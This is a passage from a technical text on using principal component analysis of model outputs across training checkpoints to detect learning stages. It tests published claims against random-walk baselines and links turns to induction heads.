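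$$\langle \gamma - Q, \gamma' \rangle = 0, \qquad \langle \gamma - Q, \gamma'' \rangle = -\lVert\gamma'\rVert^2, \qquad \langle \gamma - Q, \gamma''' \rangle = -3\langle \gamma', \gamma'' \rangle.$$

These three linear equations in the coordinates of $Q$ have exactly one solution whenever $\gamma'$, $\gamma''$ and $\gamma'''$ are linearly independent, which is true at almost every point of an ordinary curve in space. So almost every moment of training meets the definition, each with its own centre.

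The curve $(t, t^2, t^3)$ gives a concrete case. Nothing special happens to it at $t = 1$, but solving the equations there gives $Q = (20, -25, 12)$. With $u = t - 1$, the squared distance from $Q$ to the curve is

$$1158 + 16u^4 + 6u^5 + u^6,$$

which has the same kind of flat bottom as the parabola's. Hoogland and colleagues treated the flat bottoms of their form potentials as evidence for a form by definition. A better test would be to fit centres at many arbitrary times and ask whether the potentials at the claimed turns are flatter than the rest. Another possibility is to require contact of order 5, which does pick out isolated times in three dimensions, but this takes a fourth derivative and therefore even cleaner data.

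The working rule, that all three plots must agree on one centre, is much stricter. Write $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ for the scores. Adding the conditions for the two plots that include $s_1$, and subtracting the condition for the plot that doesn't, leaves a condition on $s_1$ alone. The same works for the other scores. Hoogland and colleagues derive the following equations, which must hold for every $k$:

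$$(s_k - q_k)\,s_k' = 0, \qquad s_k'^2 + (s_k - q_k)\,s_k'' = 0.$$

If a score is moving ($s_k' \neq 0$), the left equation gives $s_k = q_k$. The right equation then becomes $s_k'^2 = 0$, which is a contradiction. Every score must therefore be stationary at a form.

The reason is clearest when a path is moving only along the first component. In the two plots that include this component, the path must curve by a specific amount to stay on its circle. In the remaining plot, the path has no motion to balance this curving, so the conditions for all three plots cannot hold at the same time.

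A path that keeps moving can meet the rule only approximately, and the paper doesn't say how close it must come. Hoogland and colleagues report that they saw no points where the whole path stopped, although some of the two-dimensional plots had cusps. None of their forms is therefore exact under the strict rule.

The definition of a cusp has a smaller error. The paper requires both the first and second derivatives of the path to be zero, and states that this is equivalent to contact of order 4 with the point itself as centre. The ordinary cusp $(t^2, t^3)$ is a counterexample. Its squared distance from the origin is $t^4 + t^6$, so the contact is of order 4, but its second derivative at the origin is $(2, 0)$. A zero first derivative is enough for contact of order 4, and the paper's proof mistakenly uses one more derivative than that order involves. The error probably had little effect on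 the results, because in practice Hoogland and colleagues looked for sharp points in the plots.

A plot can show a sharp point even where the path itself is smooth. The curve $(t, t^2, t^3)$ is smooth and never stops, but a plot of its last two coordinates has a cusp at $t = 0$, because the curve is moving straight along the omitted axis there. The cusp that Hoogland and colleagues found in the plot of the regression model's first two scores could have the same cause.

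### The paper's consistency checks

Hoogland and colleagues checked the forms with the equation $(s_k - q_k)\,s_k' = 0$, which means that at the time of a form, each score $s_k$ should either be at an extremum or equal the centre's value $q_k$. They set aside the scores with an extremum nearby and compared the other six with the centre's values.

| Model and form | Component | Score of the model | Coordinate of the centre |
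|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, second form | 3 | 45 | 45 |
| Regression, third form | 1 | 64 | 61 |
| Regression, fourth form | 2 | 68 | 63 |
| Language, first form | 1 | 109 | 99 |
| Language, second form | 1 | −31 | −21 |
| Language, second form | 2 | 33 | 33 |

The numbers are close, but they provide little independent support because Hoogland and colleagues fitted the centres to the same curves. Some agreement follows from the geometry alone. When one score is at an extremum and another is changing, their plotted path runs parallel to the changing score's axis. The centre of the osculating circle lies on the line perpendicular to the path at that point, so it has the same value as the path on that axis. This holds whether or not the point is a vertex. In all six rows of the table, at least one of the other scores had an extremum nearby.

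The six scores also conflict with the other equation. They are in the table because they had no extremum nearby, so they were still changing, and a changing score cannot satisfy both equations. Hoogland and colleagues checked only one of the equations.

The forms do seem to capture several scores reaching extrema at about the same time. The paper gives coordinates for five forms, and in four of them two of the three scores had an extremum nearby. A researcher can see this in plots of the scores over time, without drawing any circles. This coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores of a random walk also have regularly related extrema. In the revised version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues dropped essential dynamics, forms and evolutes, and defined stages only by plateaus in the local learning coefficient.

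### Measuring turns without choosing axes

A projection can hide a turn that happens outside the first few components, and it can make a smooth path appear to turn sharply. Researchers can avoid both problems by measuring the turn in the full output space. The measures below need only the distances or inner products between checkpoints, which are already available from the smaller matrix $XX^{\top}$.

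The most direct one is the angle between successive displacements. If $x_i$ is the vector of outputs at checkpoint $i$ and $d_i = x_{i+1} - x_i$, the angle $\theta_i$ comes from

$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{\langle d_{i-1}, d_i \rangle}{\lVert d_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}.$$

In the two-skill example the angle is zero everywhere except at the switch, where it is 90 degrees if a checkpoint falls exactly there. Real runs are harder because of noise. Suppose a model moves in a straight line, covering a distance $v$ between checkpoints, and its outputs also fluctuate around the line by a typical distance $r$, independently at each checkpoint. The middle checkpoint's fluctuation pushes the two displacements in opposite directions, so in a space of many dimensions

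$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{v^2 - r^2}{v^2 + 2r^2}.$$

If $r$ equals $v$, a straight path appears to make a 90-degree turn at every checkpoint. If $r$ is much larger than $v$, the angle approaches 120 degrees. Measuring displacements over ten checkpoints instead of one multiplies $v$ by ten, which reduces the 90-degree turn to about 14 degrees. But it also spreads each turn over about ten checkpoints on either side, so two turns closer together than that can merge or cancel out.

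A researcher can estimate the direction of each stretch from all its checkpoints, rather than only the first and last. *Learning the Geometry of Data* describes a technique from biology, phenotypic trajectory analysis, that defines a trajectory's direction as the first principal component of its points. A researcher could apply this to a window of checkpoints before a suspected turn and another window after it, then measure the angle between the two directions. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the researcher must first make both directions point forward in training time. The method fails when the path bends inside a window, because no single direction describes the path there.

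The angle doesn't take into account how far the model moved while turning. Curvature by arc length does, since it measures the amount of turning per unit of distance along the path. A convenient version is the Menger curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the circle through three points:

$$\kappa = \frac{4 \times \text{area of the triangle}}{\text{product of its three sides}}.$$

*Topological packing statistics distinguish living and non-living matter* (2022) applied this to the development of a zebrafish embryo, using the distances between the arrangements of its cells at 90 points in time. A spike in curvature about 800 minutes after fertilisation coincided with the end of rapid cell growth in the ventral region. Later spikes were hard to match to a specific change, because many independent processes were under way across the embryo. Spikes late in the training of a large model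 will probably be hard to match for the same reason, since the model may be improving at many things at once.

Menger curvature depends heavily on the spacing of the three points. At a right-angled corner, with points a distance $h$ before and after it, the curvature is $\sqrt{2}/h$, so it grows without limit as the points get closer together. The heights of two spikes can be compared only if their points are equally spaced along the path. Noise can also produce high curvature when the model slows down. In a space of many dimensions, three checkpoints that differ only by independent fluctuations of size $r$ form a nearly equilateral triangle, with a curvature of about $1.2/r$. A model that has finished learning can therefore appear to be turning sharply all the time. Choosing points that are several times $r$ apart avoids this, but leaves few or no points in the slow parts of training.

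Change-point detection, a standard family of statistical methods, uses the whole run at once. A version suited to finding turns divides training into segments and fits a straight line to the outputs over time in each one. It chooses the breaks that minimise the total squared error plus a fixed penalty per break. In the two-skill example, a single line leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained, which is the second component's share, and one break at time 1 removes all of this error. A run with 5,000 checkpoints has about 12.5 million possible segments, which a computer can handle.

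This method gives definite dates and uses all the data, but the number of breaks depends on the penalty. A low penalty divides one gradual bend into several short segments, and a high one misses small turns. The method also adds a break where the model's speed changes suddenly, even on a straight path, because one line no longer fits. To avoid this, a researcher can fit the lines against distance travelled instead of time, although noise inflates that distance. The usual ways of setting the penalty assume that errors at different checkpoints are independent, but in training a fluctuation at one checkpoint often persists to the next, and the method then finds too many breaks. It will even divide a pure random walk, which has no stages, into segments.

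## Ruling out the turns that a random walk produces

A random walk is a path that takes each step in a random direction. It has no stages, and its middle is no different from its beginning or end. But when the walk is in a space of many dimensions, PCA produces smooth, regular curves from it, and the plot of the first two scores turns halfway through the walk. Training also consists of many small steps with a random element, so a turn in a model's output trajectory could appear for the same reason.

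### Why the scores are cosines

Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. A random walk therefore resembles the earlier examples in which a model learned two or three skills one after another, except that the walk changes direction at every step.

Suppose a walk has $n$ checkpoints and every step has length 1. Let $r_t$ be the step from checkpoint $t$ to checkpoint $t+1$, let $x_j$ be the position at checkpoint $j$, and let $s_t$ be the score of checkpoint $t$ on a component with singular value $\lambda$. The singular value decomposition gives the component's direction as

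$$v = \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\sum_j s_j x_j.$$

Centring makes no difference here, because the scores sum to zero. Over one step, the score changes by $\langle r_t, v\rangle$. Since the steps are perpendicular, $\langle r_t, x_j\rangle$ is 1 if checkpoint $j$ comes after the step and 0 if it comes before, so

$$s_{t+1} - s_t = \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\sum_{j>t} s_j.$$

Subtracting the same equation for the previous step gives

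$$(s_{t+1} - s_t) - (s_t - s_{t-1}) = -\frac{s_t}{\lambda^2}.$$

The left side is the change in the score's slope. The score therefore always bends back towards zero, in proportion to its distance from zero. A weight on a spring obeys the same equation, and its solutions are sinusoids. Because the scores sum to zero, the slope is also zero at both ends of the record, which leaves only cosines with a whole number $k$ of half-periods:

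$$s_t \propto \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \lambda_k^2 \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The variances fall as $1/k^2$, and $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, so component $k$ accounts for $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the total variance. The first three components account for 61, 15 and 7 per cent.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived these formulas from the matrix with one entry for every pair of checkpoints. At one step they divide by the variance of the uncentred walk, which is three times too large, but they then rescale the shares to sum to 1, which corrects the error. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formulas closely.

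A plot of one sinusoid against another is a Lissajous curve. For the first two scores it is a parabola. Writing $\theta = \pi t/n$, the first score is $a\cos\theta$ and the second is $\tfrac{a}{2}\cos 2\theta$, and since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$,

$$s_2 = \frac{s_1^2}{a} - \frac{a}{2}.$$

The path reaches the tip of this parabola at $t = n/2$. The third score has its extrema one third and two thirds of the way through. The paths in the examples with two and three equal skills turned at exactly these places, so the positions of those turns could not have distinguished real stages from a random walk.

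The effect can appear even when there are more checkpoints than dimensions, so saving more checkpoints than outputs doesn't rule it out. *The purposeful drunkard*, a 2025 blog post about this effect, plots the first two scores of several random walks. A walk in 5 dimensions looks random, but one with 250 points in 25 dimensions shows some of the regular shape.

### Walks that are more like training

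Unlike a simple random walk, real training has an overall direction, and its steps usually shrink. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that if a random walk also drifts steadily one way, the first component follows the drift and the others behave as they would without it. The score on the second component still completes one full cosine, so it turns halfway through. A first component that explains a very large share of the variance is therefore not evidence that the turn in the second reflects a real change in training.

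If the steps differ in length, the slope equation becomes

$$s_{t+1} - s_t = \frac{\ell_t^2}{\lambda^2}\sum_{j>t} s_j,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the length of step $t$. Take a walk that moves in equal steps for the first half of the record and then stops. Solving the equation gives shares of 73, 12 and 5 per cent, and the second score turns 32 per cent of the way through. An early turn is therefore no proof of a stage boundary either, because a walk that slows down also turns early.

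Training may also pull a model back towards a minimum of the loss. In the version that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied, an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, each step adds random noise and a pull equal to a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance from the centre. A process that starts at the centre first behaves like an ordinary walk. After about $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps it reaches a distance of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}}$$

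step lengths, where the pull balances the noise, and from then on it wanders over a sphere of that radius. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this takes about 50 steps and the radius is about 7. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the curves were almost identical to a random walk's for $\alpha = 0.0001$, visibly different for 0.001, and unrecognisable for 0.1.

This process is also relevant to the forms of Hoogland and colleagues. A path that wanders over a sphere stays at a constant distance from the sphere's centre, so its form potential is flat even though the process has no stages and never stops moving.

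Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested how closely real training matches these models by tracking the roughly 25 million parameters of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier, over 150,000 steps. The first component dominated, but the other components' shares of variance were close to a random walk's. They also ran PCA separately on 1,500 consecutive steps from the start, the middle and the end of training. The curves from the middle strongly resembled those of a random walk, and the resemblance weakened later in training. The study examined paths of parameters, but the derivation above applies to any path whose steps are nearly perpendicular, including a path of outputs.

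### Proteins and neurons

Researchers in molecular simulation encountered the problem first. In 2000 the biophysicist Berk Hess showed that the principal components of a random walk are cosines, and pointed to published protein simulations whose components also looked like cosines. Those simulations were probably too short for the protein to explore its range of shapes.

This led to a standard check called the cosine content. *Covariance analysis*, part of the manual for the widely used simulation program GROMACS, recommends it. The cosine content is the squared correlation between the score on component $k$ and a cosine with $k$ half-periods, so it runs from 0 to 1. Teaching material from the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry explains that a high value means the simulation has not reached equilibrium, but does not mean that the component's direction is meaningless. Palese (2015)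 made a similar distinction in *Random Matrix Theory in molecular dynamics analysis*. For a copper-carrying protein, he deliberately ran short simulations that had high cosine content, and used random matrix statistics to look for real correlations in them.

A network in training is not in equilibrium, so a high cosine content is expected and is little evidence for or against learning in stages. In the example with two equal skills, the path has a real corner, yet both scores have a cosine content of $96/\pi^4$, or about 0.99.

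In neuroscience, Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that data can produce oscillating components without coming from a random walk. Dyer and Kording's commentary on it, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), explains that this happens when signals change smoothly, or when they have the same shape but start at different times. PCA finds a few patterns that account for most of the variance, and for smooth signals those patterns are slow waves. Since almost everything changes smoothly over time, very different processes can have similar components.

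### The published runs

The table compares the shares of variance in the two models of Hoogland and colleagues with those of some simple processes.

| Process | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with equal steps | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Random walk that stops halfway | 73% | 12% | 5% |
| Three equal skills, one after another | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% |
| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% |

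The language model is close to the random walk with equal steps. The walk's first three components account for 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 78 per cent in each of the trained models, so it is not evidence of simple or orderly development when three components capture most of a model's path. The regression model's second component is only about half as large as the walk's, which rules out a walk with equal steps for that model, but not other processes without stages.

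The match doesn't show that the language model was moving at random. PCA depends only on the distances between checkpoints, and a model that learned many unrelated, equal-sized skills one after another would have nearly the same distances as a random walk. Its scores would also be cosines, and the second component would turn in the middle of the sequence, whatever the model was learning then.

The times of the turns are more informative. In a walk with equal steps, the second score would have an extremum at the midpoint of the run, which is step 25,000 for the language model and step 250,000 for the regression model. Hoogland and colleagues found no form near either step, but their rule that all three plots must agree would reject this turn anyway, because a walk's plot of the first score against the third is momentarily straight at the midpoint. The walk's third score would have an extremum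 a third of the way through the run, at about steps 16,700 and 166,700. The last forms they found were at steps 17,700 and 168,900, and the third score had an extremum near both. This may be a coincidence, since the models' other turns came much earlier than they would in an equal-step walk, but these two forms need further testing.

Hoogland and colleagues describe Lissajous curves as the null hypothesis and accept that a turn alone is not enough evidence of an important event in training. But they also warn against dismissing every plot that resembles such a curve. When they plotted the first four scores of each model over time, next to those of a simulated random walk, many of the models' scores looked sinusoidal only during certain stages. A sinusoidal stretch can dominate a plot of two scores even if the rest of training looks different.

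This reply rules out only a walk whose steps keep the same average length. The scores of the walk that stops halfway also look only partly sinusoidal, because they are sinusoidal for the first half of the record and constant after that. A fair comparison needs a walk that slows down when the model does. In the revised version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues cite Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on how difficult it is to study the loss landscape with such tools.

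### The developmental clock

One commenter under *The purposeful drunkard* made a stronger case for taking these curves seriously, arguing that when a process has stages, PCA tends to make the first component a "developmental clock" that measures progress instead of elapsed time. The second score would then reach its extremum at the midpoint of development, even if this is far from the middle of the record. Later components would divide development into smaller parts, which could help to locate individual stages. The commenter had seen the midpoint pattern in a few systems and partly proved the more general conjecture, but had moved on to other work and advised readers to treat it with caution.

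The walk that stops halfway supports part of this. It completes half of its movement a quarter of the way through the record. Its second score turns 32 per cent of the way through, which is closer to the midpoint of the movement than to the midpoint of the record. But this walk has no stages, so a turn near the midpoint of development cannot show that stages exist.

Real stages can also break the pattern. If a model learns one skill and then another that moves its outputs only a tenth as far, the second score still turns at the switch. The model has covered 91 per cent of the total distance by that point, so the turn marks the boundary between the skills rather than the midpoint of the movement. The claim is hard to test without a definition of development that doesn't depend on PCA.

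### Testing a turn

The first four tests below need only outputs that the researcher has already recorded, while the last two need new checkpoints, training runs or inputs.

The first test is to plot each score against training time, together with the cosine that a random walk would produce. The plot shows which parts of the curve resemble a random walk and whether the extrema fall at simple fractions of the record. Time should be measured in checkpoints, because the cosines are regular only when the rows of the table are evenly spaced. A score with several extrema close together, or with a sharp peak far from any peak of the cosine, is a better candidate for marking a training stage than one that follows the cosine throughout.

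Next, the researcher can cut the record short and repeat the PCA. A turn that reflects a change in the model should stay at the same training step, while one produced by a random walk moves when the ends of the record move. In the two-skill example, which runs from time 0 to time 2, removing everything after time 1.5 leaves the turn at time 1. In a random walk of the same length, the same cut moves the turn from time 1 to time 0.75. A moving window used during live training can also mislead, because a random walk always produces a turn in the middle of the window.

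The cut must remove a part of training in which the model was still moving. If the researcher removes the motionless half of the walk that stops halfway, the turn moves only from 32 to 25 per cent of the original record, and the researcher could easily mistake it for a stable turn. The researcher should also follow the training step rather than one particular score, because the cut can change which score turns at that step. With three equal skills, for example, only the third score has an extremum at time 1, but if the record ends at time 2, the second score has a sharp peak at time 1 instead.

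The third test compares the run with artificial data that lack the structure in question. There are several ways to make such data, and each keeps some features of the run and removes others.

| Artificial data | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the increments between checkpoints and add them up again | The increments themselves, and the start and end of the path | Their order, including when the model moved fast |
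| Give each increment a new random direction | The length of each increment and when it occurred | All consistent directions, including drift |
| Shuffle each output's values over time, separately | The range of each output | All smoothness over time |
| Shift each measure in time by a different amount | The shape of each measure's curve | The alignment between measures |

Shuffling the increments is a good test of whether the model keeps moving in one direction for a while before changing to another. In the two-skill example with 100 checkpoints per skill, shuffling mixes the two skills' increments thoroughly, so the path runs almost straight from start to finish and the second component's share falls from 20 per cent to less than 1 per cent. A random walk looks much the same after shuffling, because its increments had no meaningful order.

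This test spreads fast and slow periods evenly over the record, so a walk whose steps shrink will differ from its shuffled versions even though it has no stages. Giving each increment a new random direction avoids this problem. The researcher doesn't need to simulate these walks, because inserting the measured lengths $\ell_t$ into the slope equation gives their expected scores. If the model's turn occurs where this calculation predicts, the changing speed of training is enough to explain the turn.

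Noise can distort both tests. If the outputs jitter around a fixed position, a jump away from it is usually followed by a jump back. Shuffling or redirecting the increments breaks this pattern, so the jitter accumulates into a random walk that the real outputs did not follow. As with turning angles, measuring increments over ten checkpoints instead of one reduces the problem.

Shuffling each output's values separately is a poor test because it removes all smoothness. A random walk is quite smooth, so even a walk would look highly significant. Shuffling whole checkpoints doesn't work either, because PCA ignores the order of the rows.

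A fourth test applies when a researcher dates a stage by combining several measures, such as the turning angle, the local learning coefficient and the accuracy on some task. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used it to study the unembedding matrix, the part of a language model that turns its final internal state into logits. The researchers measured six kinds of change in this matrix between neighbouring checkpoints and combined them into a score that is high only when several kinds of change coincide. To judge whether a peak in the score was unusual, they shifted each measure in time by a separate amount, wrapping values that ran off one end of the record around to the other. The original score most exceeded the scores from the shifted measures between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through the training of the Pythia models.

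Applying this to turns raises two problems. First, many measures change fastest at the start of training, when the model as a whole does too. Shifting the measures separately removes this overlap, so a significant result near the start may show only that the model changes quickly early in training. Second, the PC scores are unsuitable as the separate measures. Their extrema are regularly arranged even in a random walk, and the shifts would destroy that arrangement, so a coincidence that PCA itself produces could look significant.

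The fifth test, for a sharp corner, is to save more checkpoints around it, repeating that part of training if necessary. If the corner becomes a rounded bend, it was partly an effect of the gaps between checkpoints, as in the earlier plots by Olsson and colleagues. It is best to project the new checkpoints onto the old components first, because repeating the PCA with extra rows changes the components. If three quarters of a random walk's checkpoints are in the first half of the record, its second score turns 41 per cent of the way through instead of halfway. A researcher who adds many checkpoints near a suspected turn and then repeats the PCA can therefore pull a random walk's turn towards them, which would look like confirmation.

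The last test is to repeat the analysis on new inputs and on new training runs with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data. Finding the turn at the same step again is weak evidence of a stage, because every random walk of the same length turns in the same place, whatever its seed and whichever outputs the researcher records. The evidence is stronger if the turn comes at different steps in different runs and an independent sign of the stage, such as the formation of an induction head, moves with it.

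The directions of the components are also worth comparing between runs if the inputs are the same. A random walk takes different directions each time, so its loadings should not agree between seeds. The subspace overlap from GROMACS is a suitable measure. For two sets of three components, it is the sum of the squared inner products between each direction in one set and each direction in the other, divided by three. Random directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.0004, but real outputs are correlated, so the chance level is higher in practice. The first component should be left out because all the runs are learning the same task and are likely to drift the same way.

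### Turns in the middle of a stage

A turn can pass these tests without marking a boundary between stages. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) describes how this happens in recordings of neurons that all respond in the same way but at slightly different times. The same calculation applies to a model whose outputs all follow one learning curve $z(t)$. If output $i$ changes by an amount $a_i$ and is ahead of the average by a small time $\tau_i$, then

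$$y_i(t) = a_i\, z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i\tau_i\, z'(t).$$

The first component follows the learning curve $z$, and the second follows its slope $z'$. For an S-shaped learning curve, the slope is greatest halfway up, so the second score peaks in the middle of the stage. This turn is tied to a particular training step, and it will recur in other runs if the same outputs tend to change first. But the model is learning only one thing, with some outputs ahead of others.

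A peak in the second score when the first score is changing fastest is a warning sign of this effect, but it isn't conclusive, because a model can also switch skills while it is learning quickly. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to compare the outputs that changed before the turn with those that changed after it.

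## Working out what changed in the model at a turn

A turn shows when the model changed, but the researcher still has to find out what it began or stopped learning then. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) linked a turn to a specific mechanism, the induction head.

### A turn that one-layer models lack

Olsson and colleagues studied 12 small transformers with one to six layers, saving 200 evenly spaced checkpoints of each. They also studied six larger models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, with 14 or 15 checkpoints each. At every checkpoint they recorded the loss on one fixed token in each of 10,000 texts. They then ran one PCA on all the small models together and another on all the large ones.

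The paths of all but the one-layer models turned during the window when in-context learning abruptly improved. Induction heads formed in the same window, which in the large models ran from about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training. Olsson and colleagues chose the window using only the in-context learning score, so they did not set it to match the turn.

One-layer models cannot form induction heads. To find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, a head needs information about the token before each position it might attend to. A head in a one-layer model has access only to the current token and the token at the position itself. In a deeper model, a head in an earlier layer can copy each token's identity to the next position, where a later head can use it.

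This makes the one-layer models a useful control. Two events can coincide because a third caused both, and there are many possible causes early in training. In the small models, for example, the learning rate was still rising when the transition began, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. The one-layer models had the same schedule and text but no turn, so neither is enough to explain the turn. The control is less useful for ruling out an effect of PCA itself. Ten of the 12 small models had more than one layer, so the shared components mainly describe those ten, and a turn specific to the one-layer models might not appear in the plot.

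Olsson and colleagues regard the one-layer exception as weak evidence by itself, because shallow models differ from deeper ones in many ways. They therefore changed the architecture to supply only the missing piece. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current token with a vector for each position, called a key. In the modified models, each key is a blend of a position's own key and the previous one:

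$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change, a one-layer model went through the same abrupt transition, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than usual. This is much better evidence than the missing turn, because the modified model still has only one layer.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Their checkpoints were saved at step numbers that doubled each time, so all but the two largest models have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only one of these falls inside the window, so the turn and the formation of induction heads could be some distance apart in training.

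To see what the models had learned, Olsson and colleagues compared the losses on individual tokens before and after the window. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, most of the changes involved repeated text. The model got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that appears several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would cause both the improvement and the error. The error is more informative, because fewer other kinds of learning would cause it.

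### What the language model's forms contain

Hoogland and colleagues tried to interpret their language model's two forms directly. The centre of a form, the point that the path appears to orbit, is a list of 10,000 numbers, one for each recorded logit. They subtracted the list's mean, divided by its standard deviation, and examined the texts with the most extreme values.

For the first form, at step 7,000, Hoogland and colleagues looked at values more than one standard deviation from the mean. Many of the high values were at positions where the next token starts with a space, which usually begins a new word, and many of the low values were at positions where the next token continues the current word. They describe the form as a heuristic of keeping words short. Their examples include exceptions on both sides, so they also plotted how often the next token starts with a space at each distance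 from the mean, next to the rate for all positions. This baseline is necessary because many tokens in ordinary text start with a space.

For the second form, at step 17,700, they used a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations. Many of the high values were at positions where the current and next tokens had appeared together earlier in the text, which is the pattern that induction heads complete. In one example, the name Europa recurred after 56 tokens. They again plotted a baseline, because common pairs such as "of the" often recur by chance in a text of 1,024 tokens. In the first five examples of low values, both tokens were the Unicode replacement character, which software prints in place of text it cannot decode. These count as repeated patterns, but they may reflect damaged files in the training data more than induction.

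These interpretations are based partly on small samples. If the values follow a bell curve, about 1,600 of the 10,000 lie above the first threshold and about 670 above the second. Hoogland and colleagues print 15 examples from each end of the first form. Eight of the 15 high examples contain the word "the", compared with three of the 15 low ones, so the form may reflect how common the next token is rather than whether it starts a word. Comparing equally common tokens that do and don't start a word would distinguish the two explanations.

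Hoogland and colleagues also point out that the first form resembles the first principal component. Its coordinates make this almost inevitable. The centre is at $(99, -5, 14)$, so its angle with the first component satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{99}{\sqrt{99^2 + 5^2 + 14^2}} \approx 0.99,$$

which is an angle of less than 9 degrees. Reading the first form is therefore nearly the same as reading the loadings of the first component, which describes the main direction of the whole run and is not specific to step 7,000. The second form, at $(-21, 33, 30)$, is a real mixture, with 18, 45 and 37 per cent of its squared length along the three components. It resembled the second component on the new-word measure, but the two differed on the repeated-pattern measure.

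The model's score on the first component fell steeply between the two forms, so along this component the model was lowering the logits of tokens that start a word relative to those that continue one. This fits the idea that the new-word pattern is a heuristic the model picks up early and later corrects. But the model could have caused much the same fall by adjusting its output biases for tokens that start with a space, without any change in its attention heads.

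The two studies also partly conflict. Hoogland and colleagues match the turn that Olsson and colleagues found to part of the first form in their own run. They associate that form with new words, and induction with the second form, more than 10,000 steps later. In their run, heads that attend to the previous token, the first half of the induction mechanism, began to develop around step 6,500, and induction heads only after step 8,500. The turn at step 7,000 is therefore too early for finished induction heads. The form may describe what the model had been learning before the turn, and induction may be what it learned next. Or the turns may be different events, since one study recorded losses and the other recorded logits.

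Hoogland and colleagues did not say what any of the four forms in their regression model represented. They interpreted the model's stages using other measurements, such as its accuracy on unusually large inputs.

### Why a component is not a mechanism

PCA makes its components perpendicular, so no pair of components can match two mechanisms that move the model in directions that are not perpendicular. This can happen when the mechanisms affect many of the same outputs. For example, an induction head and a memorised phrase can both raise the logit of the second half of a familiar name. Even when the directions are perpendicular, as in the two-skill example, the components can mix them.

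Components with similar variances are particularly unstable. Suppose two components have shares $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ of the total variance, and a new choice of texts or checkpoints introduces a small covariance $c$ between them. The components then rotate by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}.$$

If $c$ is 1 per cent of the total variance, the first two components of Hoogland and colleagues' language model, which explain 56 and 15 per cent of the variance, rotate by only 1.4 degrees, but the second and third components of their regression model, which explain 8 and 5 per cent, rotate by 17 degrees. The plane containing the two components stays the same, but an interpretation of either one may no longer hold after the rotation.

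Large or widespread changes can also hide a small mechanism. Shifting every recorded logit by 1 adds more than five times as much variance as an induction mechanism that raises 2 per cent of the logits by 3 over the same period.

Different circuits can produce the same outputs. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, induction heads rely on an earlier head that copies each token's identity to the next position. They saw evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head attends one place further along. Both circuits can lead to the same predictions on repeated text, so we can't tell them apart from the output trajectory. A single head can also affect outputs that seem unrelated. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also helped with translation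 between English, French and German.

Changes inside a model can come well before any change in its outputs. Hoogland and colleagues measured how strongly a second-layer head's choice of where to attend depends on what a first-layer head writes. Their composition score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F \,\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F},$$

where $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ determines what the first head writes, $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ determines how the second head compares positions, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The heads that later became induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near step 900. Their characteristic attention patterns appeared only after step 8,500, so the composition started more than 7,000 steps earlier. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the model laid the foundations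 of the induction circuit long before its outputs or attention showed it.

But these heads may have been doing something else at first. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) followed the individual heads of the same kind of two-layer model. At step 8,500, the future induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams, which are common groups of tokens that may have gaps between them, and they took on their final roles later. The early composition may have helped the model learn phrases before it became useful for induction.

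Outputs can also change without any change in the internal states that produce them. A logit is the inner product of the final internal state $h$ with a row $w$ of the unembedding matrix. He and colleagues split the change in a logit between two checkpoints into three parts:

$$h_2 w_2 - h_1 w_1 = (h_2 - h_1)\,w_1 + h_1\,(w_2 - w_1) + (h_2 - h_1)(w_2 - w_1),$$

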